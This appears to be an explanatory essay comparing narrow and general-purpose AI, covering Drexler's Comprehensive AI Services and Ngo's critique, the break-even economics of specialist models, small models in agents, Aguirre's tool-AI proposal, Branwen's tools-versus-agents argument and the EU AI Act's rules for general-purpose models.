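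Lean checks the proof but contributes no ideas to it. The check is useful because a language model can write a convincing proof that contains a mistake, and human readers may never find the mistake if the proof is very long. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, the engineer Eric Drexler expects the same method to spread to ordinary software, with models writing programs together with proofs that the programs work.

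The language models that won olympiad gold did not use Lean, but longer proofs are harder to trust without it. So a more capable model can drop a tool for one task and then need it for a harder one. Models may keep alternating between replacing tools and using them as they take on longer work.

Businesses also want consistent results. A payment program has to charge the same amount every time, and a language model might not. In Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026), Willem Avé of the payments company Square predicted that firms would get more creative about connecting AI agents to "deterministic systems", which always give the same output for the same input. Avé's company sells such software, so his prediction is weak evidence of what firms did, but the reason behind it is sound.

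### Narrow systems made to order

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, shows how a general-purpose model can write narrow programs. Gemini writes many versions of a program, separate software scores them, and Gemini then writes variations on the best ones. One result was a short rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. By the time of the announcement, Google had used the rule for more than a year and estimated that it recovered 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing resources. The finished rule performs only this task and runs without Gemini.

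General-purpose agents can also train narrow models. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) tested agents on 75 past Kaggle contests, which usually involve training a model for one purpose, such as sorting medical images. The best agent reached at least bronze-medal standard in 16.9 percent of the contests, and later agents did far better. The benchmark measures skill at winning contests, but the agents were doing work that machine-learning specialists do professionally.

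Training a narrow model from scratch is not the cheapest way to build one. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two cheaper ways: fine-tuning an existing model, and compressing a large model into a much smaller one. In a related method called distillation, a small model is trained to imitate a large model's answers to many questions of one kind. The general model thus helps train the narrow model that replaces it for that task.

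Using agents to build narrow systems works best where a computer can score the result, as software did for AlphaEvolve, or where the data already exist. No agent could have produced AlphaFold in 2015 through programming skill alone, because AlphaFold also needed decades of laboratory measurements. If agents become good at building narrow systems, there could be far more of these systems than today, even with far fewer people building them.

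### Drexler's services model

Drexler, who is best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed the services outcome at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Many people who worried about advanced AI imagined a single agent that would improve itself until it could do everything. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that nobody needs such an agent to get general abilities. He called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. The short version, which Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, presented at a workshop, goes roughly like this:

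1. AI systems perform tasks for people, or in other words provide services.
2. Developing an AI system is also a collection of tasks. Someone has to interpret what the client wants, suggest designs, ask for clarification, build and test the system, and upgrade it after complaints.
3. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time, as they automate others.
4. Once they have automated enough of them, the existing services can produce a new service for nearly any task that people want done.
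5. A collection of services that can do this is generally intelligent, even if none of its members is.

The fifth step depends on what "general intelligence" means. Drexler complains that people confuse the ability to learn with the ability to perform. A translation service doesn't have to learn anything while it translates, because its developers can collect examples from all its users, train a better version and replace the current one with it. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. By that definition the translator has little intelligence, though the whole system of users, developers and training programs might have a great deal.

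Drexler's services perform limited tasks but may have broad knowledge. He gives the example of translation, where knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would all help. A developer who trained the system to be accurate and cheap to run would make it use all that knowledge for translating, and plans about anything else would not help with that task.

He also thought that a self-improving general agent would offer little that the services did not. Anyone able to build the agent could use the same technology to build the services, probably sooner, and could test each service before releasing it.

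### Objections to the services model

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a superhuman AGI. He doubted that the services would remain separate. Making each service more capable makes it harder to ensure that it is safe by itself, but limiting what each can do makes it harder to combine them into something that competes with a unified system.

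One of Ngo's reasons is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on everything else he knew. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and another would write the essay. Machine learning systems that learn a whole task at once had also been outperforming systems that people had divided into parts, because people don't know which parts are best.

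Ngo also argued that different services would need many of the same abilities. People use the same memory and reasoning to write a contract and to plan a holiday. If a hundred services all need to understand English, teaching each one separately is wasteful, and a developer would do better to build one system that learns new tasks quickly.

His other main objection is that the service coordinating the others would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow long plans in order to combine them for an unfamiliar task. It would then look a lot like the general agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Moravec's medical program, which prescribed an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, lacked that broad understanding. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the coordinator could itself consist of limited services. They would then disagree about whether such a coordinator could compete with a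 unified one.

Belova and colleagues defend a new version of the services outcome, which they call a society of "domain-specific superintelligence". A small general-purpose model splits the user's question and sends the parts to expert models. If a storm delays a shipment, for example, a weather model forecasts the damage, a logistics model finds the affected goods and a legal model works out who is liable. A separate stage then checks whether the answers are consistent. They believe that if enough expert models cover enough fields, a single general model becomes unnecessary.

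Belova and colleagues still need to answer Ngo. The coordinator has to recognise that a storm raises a question of contract law, which is easy in this example but may be very hard in a case its designers did not foresee. They do list coordination as a key risk. To support their view, they cite MasRouter, which improved performance by 1.8 to 8.2 percent by choosing a suitable model for each query. That is a useful gain on known kinds of question, but it doesn't show that routing can produce general intelligence.

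### How the services model has fared

OpenAI announced GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and language models have since developed in a way that favours Ngo's view of shared abilities. Drexler has acknowledged that he imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions.

The reason is mostly cost. Suppose that training a separate system for each task costs 10 units, while a general model costs 500 units to train and 1 more to adapt to each task. Separate systems are cheaper for up to 55 tasks, but an economy has many thousands. For 100 tasks, the general model already costs less, at 600 units compared with 1,000 for separate systems.

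Drexler's description of how people would *use* AI has held up better. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he observes that systems with many components now dominate and that coordinating them has become central. A company's coding agent may use one model to plan, another to write code and a third to review it. Often all three are copies of the same general-purpose model with different instructions. Drexler was largely right that capable AI would be divided into limited roles, but he did not foresee that one general system could fill most of them.

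### When does a specialist pay for itself?

If a general model can fill any role, a specialist has to justify itself by being better or cheaper. Belova and colleagues propose that developers should stop trying to make models as general as possible and instead look for the model with the best performance in one field for its energy use and cost:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P}{E + \lambda C}$$

The developer calculates this score for each candidate model and chooses the one that scores highest. $P$ is the model's performance in the field, $E$ is the energy it uses over its lifetime, including training, and $C$ is its economic cost. The number $\lambda$ represents the constraints on deployment and in effect sets how much cost counts relative to energy.

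Taken literally, the formula can give a bad model the higher score. Suppose one model reads 95 percent of X-rays correctly and has a bottom line of 10, while another reads 60 percent correctly and has a bottom line of 1. The first scores 9.5 and the second scores 60, even though the second is wrong four times in ten. Belova and colleagues say they want at least expert-level performance, so a buyer should exclude every model below that level before using the formula.

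The formula also considers one field at a time, which is unfair to general models if it counts all of their training against each field. A general model that uses 1,000 units of energy in its lifetime compares badly with a specialist that uses 5, but if 500 fields share the general model equally, each accounts for only 2 units.

A company usually faces a simpler decision, because someone else has already trained the general model and sells access to it. If a specialist costs $F$ to build, a call to the general model costs $c_g$ and a call to the specialist costs $c_s$, the specialist pays for itself after

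$$n = \frac{F}{c_g - c_s}$$

uses. Belova and colleagues quote a price of $25 per million output tokens (fragments of text) for Claude Opus 4.6, and about $2.19 for DeepSeek-R1 when it was launched. Both are general-purpose models, but their prices will do for an example. Suppose a specialist costs $50,000 to build and runs at the lower price, and each call produces 1,000 tokens. The general model then costs 2.5 cents per call and the specialist about 0.22 cents, so the company saves 2.28 cents each time and recovers its money after about 2.2 million calls.

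The last column of this table adds $100 a day for keeping the specialist's computers running.

| Calls per day | Days to break even | Days to break even with running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,096 | Never |
| 10,000 | 219 | 390 |
| 100,000 | 22 | 23 |

The specialist also has to pay off before a new general-purpose model overtakes it. In contest programming, OpenAI's specialist held its lead for about five months. With a lead that short, a company making 10,000 calls a day would lose money, while one making 100,000 would recover the cost in the first month.

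Falling prices also delay the break-even point. If the general model's price halves after 100 days, the company making 10,000 calls a day has saved about $22,800 by then, but each later call saves only about 1 cent. Even without counting the running costs, the company breaks even after 364 days instead of 219.

Being overtaken by a general model matters less when a narrow system is already good enough. A program that sorts invoices with almost no errors can stay in use for years after a general model sorts them slightly better, as long as it remains cheaper. Replacing it also costs less than building it did, since the company can reuse the data to tune a newer model. Bridgewater's tuned model has both advantages, and it cost 13.8 times less to run than the best frontier model.

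Cheaper specialist systems would not necessarily reduce AI's total energy use. Belova and colleagues accept that people often use more of something when it becomes more efficient, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. If the cost of a query fell by 90 percent, they would expect new uses, such as always-on assistants, to absorb the savings.

### Small models inside agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, applies this economic argument to AI agents. They define a small model as one that runs fast enough on an ordinary consumer device to serve one user. In 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters fit this definition. They estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

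One argument for small models is that an agent uses only a small part of what a large model can do. A developer writes long instructions to keep the large model to one narrow job, such as reading an email and filling in a form, and then pays to run the whole model each time, including abilities the job doesn't need. The format of the answer must also be exactly right because other software has to read it. A small model trained on that one format may be more reliable at it than a large model that can produce a dozen.

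The agent's own records can provide the training data. The researchers suggest replacing a large model in stages:

1. Record the agent's calls to the model and the answers, with suitable security.
2. Once there are 10,000 to 100,000 examples, remove private information.
3. Group similar requests to find the jobs that keep coming up.
4. Choose a small model for each job and fine-tune it on the examples, perhaps by having it imitate the large model.
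5. Retrain the small models from time to time, along with the program that decides which model gets each request.

This combines manufacture and services, since the general model produces the examples that train its replacements and would remain available for conversation and difficult cases. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends the same division, with small models as the default and large ones for problems that need long reasoning or careful judgement.

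The Nvidia researchers describe the objections fairly. Large models generally understand language better than small models of the same generation, but the researchers reply that fine-tuning and extra reasoning can make up the difference on simple tasks. They are less confident about economies of scale. A provider with millions of customers can keep its machines busy all day, while a company running its own small model may have idle machines and still have to pay engineers to maintain them. The researchers consider this question unsettled, and the 2,000-call row in the table above shows why it matters.

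Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question, although the paper presents the views as the researchers' own. The company makes the chips that run most large models, which could give it a reason to favor them. It may also benefit from small models, since it sells graphics cards for personal computers and the paper cites Nvidia's own small models and its software for running them. Cheaper agents could also lead people to run many more of them, which would benefit a chipmaker.

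However, a small model is not necessarily narrow. Several of the paper's examples, such as Microsoft's Phi-2, are small general-purpose models that write code and answer questions on many subjects. If these become good enough, they could replace both large general models and narrow ones.

### What firms and the public use

The many figures on adoption seldom distinguish between general and specialised systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in February 2026. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. These numbers show that general-purpose models have become ordinary consumer products, but not which systems banks and factories use.

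The evidence about companies is older. The Nvidia paper cites a 2025 survey by the software company Cloudera in which more than half of large firms were using AI agents, and it acknowledges that most agents then sent their requests to a large general-purpose model. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers in 2024 and found that firms had fine-tuned only 9 percent of their models in production. Fine-tuning has since become easier, as Harvey's and Bridgewater's projects show, so the share may be higher now.

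Rates of fine-tuning are low, but firms may still use general models for narrow purposes. Bengio and colleagues note that developers frequently adapt these models to particular fields. A company can do this without changing the model, by giving it instructions and access to company documents. A customer-service bot that discusses only refunds may run on the same model as a general-purpose chatbot. Narrow AI therefore looks much more common if we count applications rather than the models they run on.

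### Should people choose narrow AI?

Developers and customers may choose whichever systems they find cheapest or best, but a society could also decide that some general systems are too dangerous to build. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues for such a decision in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these properties can be extremely useful and still remain under human control. AlphaFold, for example, is very capable but narrow, and it does nothing until someone gives it a protein.

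Aguirre wants developers to concentrate on such systems, which he calls tool AI. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run a model. He also proposes strict liability for the makers of systems that combine all three properties, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Makers of narrower or more passive systems would face lighter rules. Strict liability would change the break-even calculation, because the price of a highly autonomous general system would have to include insurance.

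Limits on computing are easier to enforce than limits on generality, since officials can count chips more easily than they can measure how general a model is. But computing limits fit Aguirre's aim imperfectly. A huge weather model could exceed a limit even though it is narrow, and as training methods improve, developers can build a more general model within the same limit.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents even if everybody preferred tools. Part of his argument is economic. A tool recommends an action and waits for a person to approve it, while an agent acts immediately, so a business that uses agents will be faster and need fewer staff. In trading, requiring a person to approve each order would make the system worthless.

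Branwen also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. Unlike a tool that processes every question in the same fixed way, a system that has learned to choose actions can choose what to calculate next, which examples to learn from and when to look something up. OpenAI's o3 is a good example, because it learned during training to check its fast programs against slow ones.

In response to the economic part, Drexler accepted that people in markets and on battlefields would be under pressure to hand over quick tactical decisions. But he thought a government or company deciding on its strategy would face little pressure to give up control, because it has more time and more to lose, and can have people evaluate an AI system's advice before acting on it. Ngo was not convinced, arguing that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on the advice. This disagreement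 seems to be the crux of the tool AI debate, and it depends on whether people can still catch important mistakes in advice from systems that know more than they do.

Even if Branwen is right, his argument is about the difference between tools and agents, which is separate from the difference between narrow and general systems. AlphaZero chooses its own moves, so it is an agent in a small way, but it can only play board games. A chatbot that only answers questions is general without being much of an agent. Competition could therefore fill the world with narrow agents, and a ban on autonomous AGI could leave people with very general tools. Aguirre's proposal allows for both, so it is less of a defence of narrow AI than the word "tool" suggests.

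### General-purpose models in European law

The European Union's AI Act covers both narrow and general AI, with separate rules for general-purpose models. It regulates most AI systems according to what people use them for. A program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk whether its maker built it from scratch or from a chatbot, although most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

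The rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, do not depend on how a model is used. The Act defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

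The European Commission's guidelines give companies a rough test for "significant generality". A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that exceeds the computing threshold but can only transcribe speech does not count, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

The guidelines also cover specialized models made from general ones. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on the duties of a general-purpose provider only if the tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, that would be more than $10^{24}$ operations, far more than most companies would use to tune it to read contracts. The original provider therefore remains responsible for the model, and the company that tuned it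 is responsible for the contract-reading product.

That division requires a clear distinction between a model and a system, and Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, found that existing definitions don't provide one. They propose that "model" should mean the trained parameters and the network's design, and "system" the model plus everything around it, including the interface. Their example of the difficulty is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 over its use of personal data. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the data might already have shaped the model, which the changes to the service could not alter.
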